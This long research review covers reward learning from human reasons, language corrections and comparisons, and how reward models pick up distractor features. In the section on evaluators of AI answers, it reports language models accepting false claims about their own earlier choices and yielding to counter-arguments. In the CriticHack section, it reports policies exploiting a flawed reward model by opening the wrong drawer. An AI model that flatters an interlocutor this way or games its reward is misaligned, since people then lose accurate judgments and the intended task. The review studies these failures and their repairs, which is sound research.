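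One result in the journal version is harder to explain as a difference in speed. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that as bare comparisons accumulated, the reward model predicted preferences better but the trajectories selected with it got worse. This happened in both tasks, and corrections did better on both measures. The pattern with bare comparisons resembles reward misidentification. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the model fitted typical trajectories at the expense of the best ones. They didn't examine which features the reward relied on, so causal confusion is only one possible cause. The test was also mild, because the reward model was only used to select from a few dozen existing trajectories, and no policy was trained that could exploit its errors.

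### Ten people and a spoon

Yang and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person answered 20 comparisons and typed 20 corrections. Half the people started with comparisons and the other half with corrections. After every five answers, each person used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest.

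Corrections took 11.3% less time per question than comparisons, including typing, because people watched one trajectory instead of two and didn't have to choose between nearly equal ones. Ratings over the whole session were also significantly higher with corrections (p < 0.05), although they dipped between the fifth and tenth corrections. Nine people favoured corrections for time efficiency, and one favoured comparisons. Eight people favoured comparisons for convenience, and six favoured corrections.

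The headline figure, a 23.9% higher subjective score, comes from a survey at the end. The score averages answers to questions such as how quickly the robot adapted, whether people noticed it learning, and how this affected their trust. A robot that visibly responds to "move faster" will probably score well on such questions regardless of what its reward model has learned about pans.

The instructions also made the task easier for the language method. People were asked to get the spoon and avoid the pan, and the suggested phrases covered speed, the pan and skill with the spoon, which were the three features behind the training phrases. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often vaguer (for example, "Be careful around that stove") and that their phrases change only one feature at a time.

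Hirota and colleagues also adapted the rule from *Asking Easy Questions* to choose which trajectory to show. In a study with ten more people, this raised the survey score by 8.31% over random choice. The ratings of the robot's behaviour were not significantly better, perhaps because each person saw 20 of only 32 available trajectories.

### A direction without a cause

People can also correct a robot without naming any feature. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses cues such as "more to the left", each of which applies to a single action. The agent already has a reward, such as 10 points for reaching a goal, but receives it so rarely that ordinary trial and error makes little progress.

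A neural network learns from the cues to predict how a person would adjust any action in any state. The software applies this adjustment repeatedly until the action hardly changes, and the agent carries out the result. During training, the software adjusts actions only in every second episode, so that the agent still explores on its own. Here too, the designer sets the size of each adjustment, for example 20 degrees when guiding a walking robot's exploration.

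Programs supplied most of the cues. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 cues cut the training needed by about a third. It took five times as many labels to do the same when the labels only marked actions as good or bad. For a four-legged robot finding its way around obstacles, 350 to 500 cues were enough, compared with almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels. The researchers also gave 500 cues themselves in less than 40 minutes, by choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal", and the resulting policy worked on a real robot.

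This helps speed up training, but a cue contains no reason. In one experiment, a robot initially passed obstacles on the left and right equally often. After learning from about 500 cues, it took the preferred side 96% of the time. If the person wanted it on the left because the floor on the right was wet, the robot could not tell from the cues that it should change its habits once the floor dried. The correction "Stay off the wet floor" would at least include the condition.

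### A push and a sentence

A physical push is ambiguous in the same way as a cue. If a driver steers an automated car away from a traffic cone, the car also moves off the centre of its lane, and a learner may infer that the driver dislikes the centre. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the steering correction with what the driver says at the time.

GPT-4o reads the sentence along with the changes that the push made to each feature. It picks out the relevant features, proposes a change to each weight, and gives its confidence. The method then updates each weight by

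(v × Δ + μ) / (v × p + 1)

where Δ is the change that the push made to the feature and μ is the change that GPT-4o proposes for its weight. The number v is large when GPT-4o is unsure, which gives the push more influence. The number p is large for features that GPT-4o considers irrelevant, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

Suppose the driver says "stay away from the cones", v is 1, and p is 1 for the cone and 100 for the lane:

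| Feature | Δ | μ | Update from the push alone | Update with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the cone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Staying centred in the lane | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.01 |

The sentence prevents almost all of the mistaken change to the lane's weight. The push also supplies some information that a sentence lacks, because the size of the push indicates how far the driver wanted to go.

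Abi Nader and colleagues measured how far the learned weights were from the true ones. This measure is better evidence about causal confusion than held-out accuracy, because a weight on the wrong feature counts as an error even if it never causes a wrong prediction. On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.594 with pushes alone and 0.076 with pushes and sentences. Averaged over four roads, the error was lower after one push with a sentence than after four pushes alone.

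Knowing which feature the sentence was about gave only part of the benefit. When the method used GPT-4o's choice of features but not its proposed changes, the error on the same road was 0.303. In a robot arm task, this version hardly improved on pushes alone (0.100 against 0.102), while the full method reached 0.044. GPT-4o's proposed changes probably reflect a general assumption that drivers avoid cones, and the simulated driver did care strongly about cones, so a driver with unusual preferences would be a harder test.

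Fifteen people without special expertise then taught the simulated car using a steering wheel and their voices. The learned result was significantly closer to the target with both kinds of input than with pushes alone (p = 0.040) or sentences alone (p = 0.015). Real speech was messier than simulated speech. Some people gave instructions like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the features, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Abi Nader and colleagues showed participants the driving they should aim for, so the study doesn't test whether people can explain their own preferences. It also has no condition with bare comparisons.

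### When the scene changes

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) comes closest to testing language corrections under shifted conditions. Its method, FLEX, uses corrections to edit the list of features in the reward, then learns their weights from demonstrations. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop to the list, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance from a wooden bowl.

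In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee past electronics, a candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile ones. Each table also held a distractor, such as a wooden bowl. The evaluator gave five corrections, one per stage, and the objects changed after each one. The researchers then tested the reward learned at each stage on all five stages, including those with objects the robot had not yet encountered.

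FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well on all the stages. A method that could add features but not remove them got worse with more corrections, because it accumulated irrelevant features. So an accurate correction can still leave an irrelevant feature in the reward if the software handles it badly.

All the methods in this experiment received corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether corrections work better than comparisons. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense to decide how far to broaden a feature. If someone wants to protect a laptop but doesn't care about an old phone, the robot would avoid both. FLEX doesn't account for amounts either, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect on the laptop's weight in the reward.

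*Masked IRL*, which pairs instructions with demonstrations instead of correcting a trajectory, includes a more direct check for distractors. The researchers added random noise to the parts of the state that an instruction made irrelevant and measured how much the reward changed. It changed less than in a model that received the instruction only as an extra input, as expected, because training had penalised this kind of change. The reward also picked better trajectories, which is stronger evidence. The gap between their true reward and the best available was 45% smaller, or 59% smaller when the relevant parts of the state were known perfectly.

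Nobody has yet run this kind of check on rewards learned from corrections and from bare comparisons side by side. An experimenter could keep the stove at the right-hand end of the counter throughout training, have one group of evaluators make comparisons and another give corrections for the same amount of time, and then move the stove to the left. The result for Yang and colleagues' method would depend heavily on the preparation stage. If the encoder had been trained only with the stove on the right, "farther from the stove" could have come to mean "farther left", and the correction would send the arm towards the stove.

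## Whether evaluators' reasons are true, complete and worth their cost

Ticked features, written reasons and language corrections help only if they accurately reflect what the evaluator wants. A simulated evaluator derives its reason from the true reward, but asking a person can go wrong in four ways. Suppose someone prefers the clip in which the robot arm lifts the large red box, because they need a box big enough for toys. They may invent a reason after choosing, such as "the arm moved more smoothly". They may give only one of several reasons, saying "size" when they also like red. They may say something true but too vague to use, such as "it did the job better". Being asked for a reason may also change their choices, by drawing them towards whatever is easiest to put into words.

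### What a false reason costs

In the size-and-colour example, which has three candidate rewards, a learner given only comparisons chooses a large blue box over a small red one with probability 0.50. The large blue box is the right choice if the evaluator cares about size, and one answer of "size" raises the probability of choosing it to 0.81.

Now suppose the same evaluator says "colour". The answer multiplies the three candidates by 0.018, 0.500 and 0.982, so their probabilities become 0.012, 0.333 and 0.655. The probability of the right choice falls to

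0.012 × 0.982 + 0.333 × 0.500 + 0.655 × 0.018 ≈ 0.19

Each true reason gains the learner 0.31 and each false one loses it the same amount, so trusting reasons this much helps on average only if more than half of them are true.

The designer can make the learner more cautious by assuming a lower rationality β for the feature question. In the table, β is 1 for the comparisons and varies for the reasons.

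| Assumed β for reasons | After a true reason | After a false reason | Average if 80% are true | Average if 40% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A lower β shrinks the gain and the harm equally, so the break-even point stays at one half. The break-even point is higher under cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. About 67% of reasons then have to be true at a β of 1, and about 58% at a β of 0.25.

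It also matters whether the errors repeat. Later answers will correct an occasional wrong tick, but an evaluator who is wrong about their own taste will say "colour" again, and the probability of the right choice drops to 0.12.

An incomplete reason misleads the learner in a similar way. Someone who cares equally about size and colour would be indifferent between the large blue box and the small red one, and under the learner's model would name each feature half the time. But they may name size every time, because it sounds like the better reason for choosing a storage box. After two such answers, the learner's estimate of the probability that they would choose the large blue box is 0.88, when the true probability is 0.50.

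Vague reasons are safer. "It did the job better" is equally likely under all three candidates, so it leaves the learner's probability at 0.50 and only wastes time. A vague reason becomes harmful if software guesses which feature the person meant, as GPT-4 sometimes did in PREDILECT.

### Plausible reasons for liking stockings

The best-known evidence against the accuracy of people's stated reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

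Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by working out what would plausibly lead somebody to make it, much as an outsider would, rather than by recalling how they made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by varying five facts about a job applicant, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated with the facts' actual effects at 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence, but at −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. Observers who had read only a summary of the facts gave almost the same answers as the participants, both right and wrong.

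These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because each correlation rests on only five points, one for each fact. A 95% confidence interval around −0.31 would run from about −0.94 to 0.79. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that people who named some other cause may have named a more important one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but found no research programme that continued its work.

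Nisbett and Wilson themselves say that reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates. The size of a box that has to hold toys meets the first two conditions. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook the order in which they saw things, the surroundings, and events that didn't happen. Software can control for order by showing the better clip on the left half the time. Events that didn't happen are harder to handle. An evaluator may prefer a clip partly because the arm didn't knock over a cup, but nothing in the clip would remind them to say so. Methods that treat unmentioned features as irrelevant will therefore tend to drop safety conditions.

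Menus carry a different risk, because people may wrongly say yes when asked directly whether something influenced them. In another of the 1977 studies, people watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but when the experimenter asked, 55% said it had lowered at least one of them. A menu that lists "background" could similarly lead evaluators to select it when it hadn't affected their preference.

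The stocking study is less of a problem for reward learning than for psychology, because the third premise requires only that a stated reason be true of what the evaluator wants. If an evaluator chose a clip partly because it was on the right but says the reason was "size", that is a false account of the choice. The stated reason may still be true of what they want, since nobody wants a robot to earn reward for appearing on the right.

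A halo effect can make a reason false in both ways. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a lecturer who was either warm or cold, with the same accent and appearance in both versions. Students who saw the cold version disliked the accent and said this had made them like the lecturer less, but in fact their dislike of the lecturer had made them dislike the accent. Similarly, someone who likes a clip because of the box may come to see the arm's movement as smoother and tick "smoothness".

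### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found little sign that false reasons sound different from true ones, which suggests that it would be hard for software to filter out the false ones. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it.

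People noticed 13% of 354 swaps on the spot, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

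The size of the effect varies. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, a later experiment with 60 people, found that participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, again counting later reports.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, conclude that people mostly know what they chose but hesitate to contradict the experimenter. In two experiments with 64 people in total, they showed swapped photographs on a screen for five seconds while a camera measured participants' pupils. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them, and participants often admitted later that they had noticed and said nothing. Participants also detected swaps more easily when the pictures were clearly different, although the 2005 study had found no effect of similarity.

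This is encouraging about how well people know themselves, but when someone politely explains a picture they didn't choose, a false reason still enters the dataset. A simple remedy is an interface that keeps both clips and the recorded choice in view and includes a button for "that isn't what I picked".

Choice blindness experiments show that people can give a convincing reason that isn't true, but not how often they do so in ordinary reward learning, where nobody swaps the clips and evaluators explain choices they actually made.

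### Evaluators of AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the swap on the kind of labelling that companies use for language models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, participants next saw a page that presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, and were asked why it was better. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

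One participant had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. When they were shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate. Other explanations drew on the answer that the person had actually chosen, and some were too general to match to either answer.

The test made swaps easy to miss because the page showed only one answer, without its letter or the alternative beside it. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs probably had no clear winner. It should be easier to notice that a large box has become small between two screens than that one mediocre paragraph has replaced another.

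Wu then reversed some of the labels in a large dataset and trained reward models on them. With 10% of the labels reversed, held-out accuracy fell by 0.9 points, while the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.22. The wrong labels therefore pushed the model towards length, a typical distractor, and accuracy hardly showed it. This experiment doesn't measure the harm from choice blindness, though. In the study with people, the swap came after the choice, so the recorded preference was still correct and only the reason was wrong. Wu didn't train a reward model on the false reasons.

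Using language models as evaluators doesn't avoid the problem. Wu told 15 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and asked them to elaborate. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of the models that objected were only checking their earlier text. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of false claims, but 52% when its first reply had contained a choice without an explanation. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but argued for the other answer, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

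### When people know what they care about

The strongest defence of self-report is also the study closest to reward learning with a list of features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights fitted to the participants' choices.

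Each person's correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 with films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 for the three attributes that each person weighted most, so people weren't just good at listing what they had ignored.

Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for guessing the weights accurately. The participants knew their own weights better than the observers did. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this standard, that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's. Morris and colleagues think the older research underestimated people partly because it assumed that everybody adds up all the attributes. In their own data, only 40% did, and the rest used shortcuts.

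Some of those shortcuts make a single ticked reason more complete than it seems. About half the participants in the experiments with homes relied on one attribute, so naming it would have given a learner nearly all of their reasoning. With films, only 15% did.

This evidence supports the third premise, at least for listed features. Its main limit is that the screen listed each attribute, whereas someone evaluating a trajectory has to notice, for example, that the arm passed close to a cup. People also described how they weigh attributes in general, not why they made a particular choice.

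The researchers could check the reports only because they varied the attributes independently. If every large box is red, nobody can tell from the choices whether an evaluator who says "size" is right. Reasons are most useful to a reward learner in such cases, which are also where they are hardest to check.

### Whether asking changes the choice

Evaluators usually explain a choice after making it, so the explanation can't change that choice. Being asked for reasons can still affect their later choices, because they come to expect the question.

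Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than the others did. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives the correlations as 0.11 for the students who analysed their reasons and 0.55 for the others. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and both analysing reasons and rating every attribute of every course reduced agreement with experts. The rating task is closer to questionnaires that ask an evaluator about each feature in turn.

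Wilson and Schooler explain the result by saying that people look for reasons that come easily to mind and then judge by those reasons. But most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have forgotten the taste. The MIT Press Reader notes that five students in an early version explained each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, though five is too few to settle the matter. Unlike the students, an evaluator who forgets a clip can replay it. Agreement with experts is also a questionable standard for a learner meant to find out what one particular person likes.

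The effect may be weaker when somebody has already put the features into words. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, gave 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments. One group then spent four minutes writing reasons for and against each apartment. Their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of students who rated the apartments immediately, after thinking silently or after doing a distracting task. With roughly 38 students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

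The jam study does suggest caution about one result that favours asking for reasons. In the pilot study by Basu and colleagues, people seemed to compare drives more consistently when they also named a feature. The students' jam ratings also matched their stated reasons closely, but those ratings had moved away from the experts' ratings. If evaluators start choosing by whichever feature is easiest to name, their answers will become more consistent and the learner will fit them better, but the reward will describe a simplified version of what they want.

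An experimenter could test whether asking for reasons changes evaluators' later choices by asking half of them for reasons, then giving everyone the same pairs without the question and comparing the two groups' choices.

### The same time spent on comparisons

Even a true reason is worth asking for only if the evaluator couldn't have used the time better. Suppose a comparison takes c seconds and a reason takes r seconds more. Let v be the share of available pairs that break the correlation, as a large blue box against a small red one does. Under Basu's model, one truthful answer of "size" is as informative as one comparison of that kind. If the software picks pairs at random, it takes c/v seconds on average to reach one. The reason is therefore the better use of time when

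r < c / v

If each comparison takes 4 seconds and half the pairs break the correlation, a reason is worth asking for if it takes up to 8 seconds. If one pair in 20 breaks it, the limit is 80 seconds. If none do, no number of extra comparisons can replace the reason. The limit is lower if reasons are less reliable than comparisons.

In the ReCouPLe results for Pick, 200 comparisons with reasons led to a better reward than 2,000 without. If a comparison takes four seconds, evaluators could spend roughly 36 seconds on each reason before the 200 took as long as the 2,000. That is plenty of time to type "the cube is larger". But a program supplied the reasons in this experiment, and they were always true.

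Guan et al. and Dai et al. held people's teaching time fixed, and in both studies the marks were worth the time, but neither study used comparisons. Basu et al., Holk et al. and Peng et al. used comparisons, but held the number of questions fixed instead of the time.

The study by Morris and colleagues suggests a faster way to ask. Their participants rated nine attributes once, after all 100 choices. If each rating or tick takes five seconds, the ratings take 45 seconds in total, compared with 500 for ticking a reason after every choice. Ratings at the end also can't influence the choices. They would miss reasons that apply only to one clip, and memory of particular clips would fade, but one set of ratings might be enough for a reward made of a few listed features.

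### When to ask for a reason

Software can also save time by asking only when the answer is likely to be informative. The rule from *Asking Easy Questions*, which subtracts the evaluator's own uncertainty from the learner's, works for reasons as well as comparisons. In the example with the boxes, at a β of 1, it gives the following values in bits:

| Question about a large red and a small blue box | Learner's uncertainty | Evaluator's noise | Expected information |
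|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Which feature decided it? | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| The same, after one answer of "size" | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| The same, after two answers of "size" | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The first reason is worth more than the next two together, which fits the finding that ReCouPLe kept much of its advantage when only a quarter of the pairs had a reason. Dividing the value of each question by the seconds it takes to answer puts comparisons and reasons on the same scale, so the software can select whichever question scores higher.

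Asking for reasons only when the learner can't predict the choice would fail here, because the learner already assigns a 98% probability to the evaluator picking the large red box. It would also mean asking about close pairs, where people have the least basis for an answer. Wu found that language models accepted false claims about their choices more readily when their original preference was weak, and people may do the same.

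The better signal is agreement about the choice but disagreement about the reason. With a list of features, the software can calculate this directly, as in the table. With neural reward models, it could train several on the same comparisons, recolour the box in a clip and check whether their scores diverge. If they do, an evaluator's reason would show which models to keep, but someone has to think of recolouring the box first.

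## Reducing causal confusion without asking for reasons

The fifth premise says that no easier remedy works as well as asking why. The simplest remedy is a better pair of clips.

### One colour-swapped pair

A reward for size and an equal reward for redness explain an evaluator's choice of a large red box over a small blue one equally well, no matter how often the evaluator repeats it. A single choice of a large blue box over a small red one can separate the two rewards. If each reward gives 5 points for its feature, this choice adds 0.007 to the loss of the size reward and 5.007 to the loss of the redness reward. If the two rewards were equally likely before, the size reward is now about 150 times as likely as the redness reward, regardless of how many choices of the first kind came earlier.

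If evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, one swapped pair gives odds of about 17 to 1, and two give about 280 to 1. A neural network may need more swapped pairs, because it can memorise one as an exception and keep scoring by redness everywhere else.

Ruling out several distractors takes more comparisons than ruling out one. If eight features have always occurred together and only one matters, three error-free comparisons can find it, because each can compare a trajectory that has half of the remaining candidates with one that has the other half. An evaluator who truthfully ticks the feature on a list of eight identifies it in one answer. If each comparison takes four seconds, the list is the better choice when ticking it takes less than 12 seconds.

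Sometimes nobody can collect such pairs. The designer may not have noticed that colour and size go together. The recordings may already exist, with no robot available to make new ones. The missing clip might show something dangerous, such as a spoon moving behind a patient's head. Or the features may be physically linked, as size and weight are for solid blocks of one material. That link causes errors only when somebody brings in blocks of another material, and an evaluator's reason could prevent them.

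### Holding the scene still, or redesigning it

In *CHOP* (2026), a study of robot navigation, annotators compare two paths drawn on the same camera image and pick the safer or more appropriate one. Suppose the reward is f(scene) + g(path). The scene is the same for both paths, so f cancels out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses, and the background can't explain any preference. Nobody has to list background features. But this doesn't help when features of the paths themselves are correlated, for example if the safer path is nearly always the longer one.

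In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use software to choose both the trajectories to compare and the layout of the scene, such as the positions of objects on a table. Their method assumes the reward is a linear function of listed features and keeps a collection of plausible sets of weights. It picks a few sets that differ strongly, computes the best trajectory under each, and looks for the pair whose comparison should be most informative. If a robot that avoids laptops and a robot that avoids fruit would take the same route, comparing their routes cannot separate the two rewards, but moving the laptop can make the routes differ.

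In simulation, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.98 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.91 for a delivery robot choosing its streets. A method that used queries about variations on its current best guess, all in one environment, levelled off at around 0.6. Tung and colleagues computed these correlations over a grid of feature values that vary independently, so a reward that relied on a coincidence would score badly. The correlations are therefore better evidence than held-out accuracy. Searching for informative scenes generally worked better than picking scenes at random, although random movements in random scenes remained competitive in the delivery task.

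Twenty-five people then answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods. In the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 with designed scenes and 0.75 with random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the delivery task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a statistically significant difference. People also found the designed comparisons easier. The researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study doesn't show how well the method finds people's own preferences. Still, six answers without reasons were enough to recover most of a reward with four or five weights, so designed comparisons are a strong baseline for explanations to beat wherever a simulator can rearrange the scene.

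### Finding the exceptions in a fixed dataset

Offline learning is harder because the evaluator can only compare existing recordings. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks to study causal confusion in this setting. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks to the goal and stops there has calm water, so the reward model can mistake calm water for the goal. In the other three, 90% of the training scenes share a coincidence that the test removes. For example, most of the keys the agent has to fetch are yellow.

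Their method, IMPEC, builds a ranking of recordings:

1. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each of its parameters instead of a single value. The software can therefore draw several reward functions that fit the answers so far.
2. It selects the recording whose place in the ranking would tell it most about which of these functions is right.
3. The evaluator compares that recording with a few others to find its place, much as a card player inserts a card into a sorted hand.
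4. Every pair in the ranking becomes training data. A ranking of 30 recordings gives up to 435 pairs, far more than the evaluator compared.

The water is also calm in a recording where the agent stops halfway. A reward for calm water would rank that recording high and a reward for reaching the goal would rank it low, so it is a good recording for the software to ask about.

The table shows the average true reward of the trained policies over five runs. "Information gain" and "volume removal" are two existing rules for choosing one pair at a time. Every method could ask 300 questions for most tasks and 600 for Lava-Position and Go to Door. The last column compares IMPEC with randomly chosen pairs.

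| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

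IMPEC had the highest average in five tasks, but the evidence is strong only for Lava-Position. The averages mostly reflect how often a run learned the wrong goal. In a further experiment with 25 runs per method, two runs failed with IMPEC and six failed with random pairs (p = 0.08).

Using more random pairs also helped. Some runs still failed with 900 pairs, but with 1,500 the results were about as consistent as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 pairs that IMPEC started with. IMPEC's evaluator answered 300 questions in total, so the random pairs required closer to five times as much effort from the evaluator.

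In the cube tests of Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, ten times as many comparisons couldn't make up for missing reasons. The results probably differ because each cube task had one fixed colour pattern, whereas Chen and colleagues included recordings from nearly random and half-trained policies, some of which would have broken the pattern. IMPEC depends on such exceptions. If calm water and the goal coincide in every recording, the two rewards rank all the recordings the same way, so no choice of recordings can distinguish them.

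### Letting a language model alter the trajectory

Software can also generate the exceptions. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the evaluator with a language model given a description of each trajectory and a vision-language model given selected frames. Each model compares the pair several times, and weighted rules combine their judgments. Before training, the language model also writes programs that produce reasonable starting trajectories, so that the early comparisons aren't all between equally bad attempts.

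When there is a clear preference, the language model picks a step that it thinks decided the matter and alters it to make the trajectory worse, for instance by delaying the gripper. It then judges the altered version, and the software keeps it only if it comes out worse than the original. A causal auxiliary loss tells the reward model where the difference lies:

- At an altered step, the loss is log(1 + exp(r_altered − r_original)), which falls as the original's lead grows.
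- At every other step, it is (r_original − r_altered)², which is zero when the two rewards are equal.

Suppose the three steps score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 in the original and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 in the altered version, and the edit was at the second step. The loss is 0.47 for the edited step plus 0.09 for the other steps, or 0.56. The third step's scores can differ because the language model also smooths the steps next to an edit. Further away, the states are identical, so the reward model gives them identical scores whatever it has learned, and they add nothing to the second term. This term therefore can't remove a reward for a distractor that is present throughout both versions, such as a lamp that stays on.

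On eight simulated tasks, PRIMT did better than other methods that use AI labels. It was competitive with training on labels computed from the true reward, and did better on two tasks. Wang and colleagues also removed one part at a time in two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object, with five runs each. Without the starting trajectories, learning was slower but ended at about the same level. Without the altered trajectories, the final success rate fell markedly, and it also fell when they kept those trajectories but dropped the causal loss. The paper presents this loss as a way of crediting the right steps, and the experiments had no planted distractor or shifted test, so they don't show that the loss reduces causal confusion.

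The type of edit determines which rewards it can count against. PRIMT's edits have to make the trajectory worse, so they change something that matters. In the box example, such an edit would pair a large red box with a small red one. If s is the weight on size, this pair adds log(1 + exp(−s)) to the loss, which pushes s up and leaves the weight on colour unchanged. The pair counts against a reward for redness only, but a reward for both size and redness still fits. An edit that changed the colour and kept the preference would count against that reward too, but it is safe only if an evaluator has said that colour doesn't matter.

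### When the automatic evaluator is confused

AI labels save people's time, but an AI evaluator can make the same mistake as the reward model it trains. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 automatic evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. General-purpose vision-language models detected dropped objects fairly well. When a robot put an object in the wrong place, they reported a setback barely more often than they did overall. Specialised evaluators did better, but each caught at most half of these cases. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction, and more labels from the same evaluator would repeat the error.

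In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on such a reward. They told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and used Robometer, an existing reward model for robots, to score its attempts.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in opening the wrong drawer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
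| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. It scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

The last row of the table shows the repair. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, redraws the frames and has Robometer score them again. Opening the wrong drawer therefore earns no reward. The repair also helped on a real arm. Policies trained on re-rendered frames opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, with about the same success rate.

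Evaluators don't have to explain anything, but the instruction serves much the same purpose as a reason because it identifies, once for the whole task, which object matters. The method also shares a weakness with swaps based on unmentioned features, because it assumes that anything left unmentioned doesn't matter. If the arm opened the right drawer and knocked over a vase, the simulator would stand the vase up again before scoring. Outside a simulator, nobody can put the objects back and film the same attempt again.

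### The robot says what it is unsure of

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot names a feature, and the person answers by demonstrating the task again. Merker and colleagues aim to recover causal features that the first demonstrations neglected, rather than to remove distractors.

The software measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation in demonstrations by simulated people who did or didn't attend to the feature. It treats a feature that varies widely as possibly neglected. A language model screens out features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." In simulation, up to five new demonstrations about the identified features generally improved the reward faster than demonstrations about randomly chosen features.

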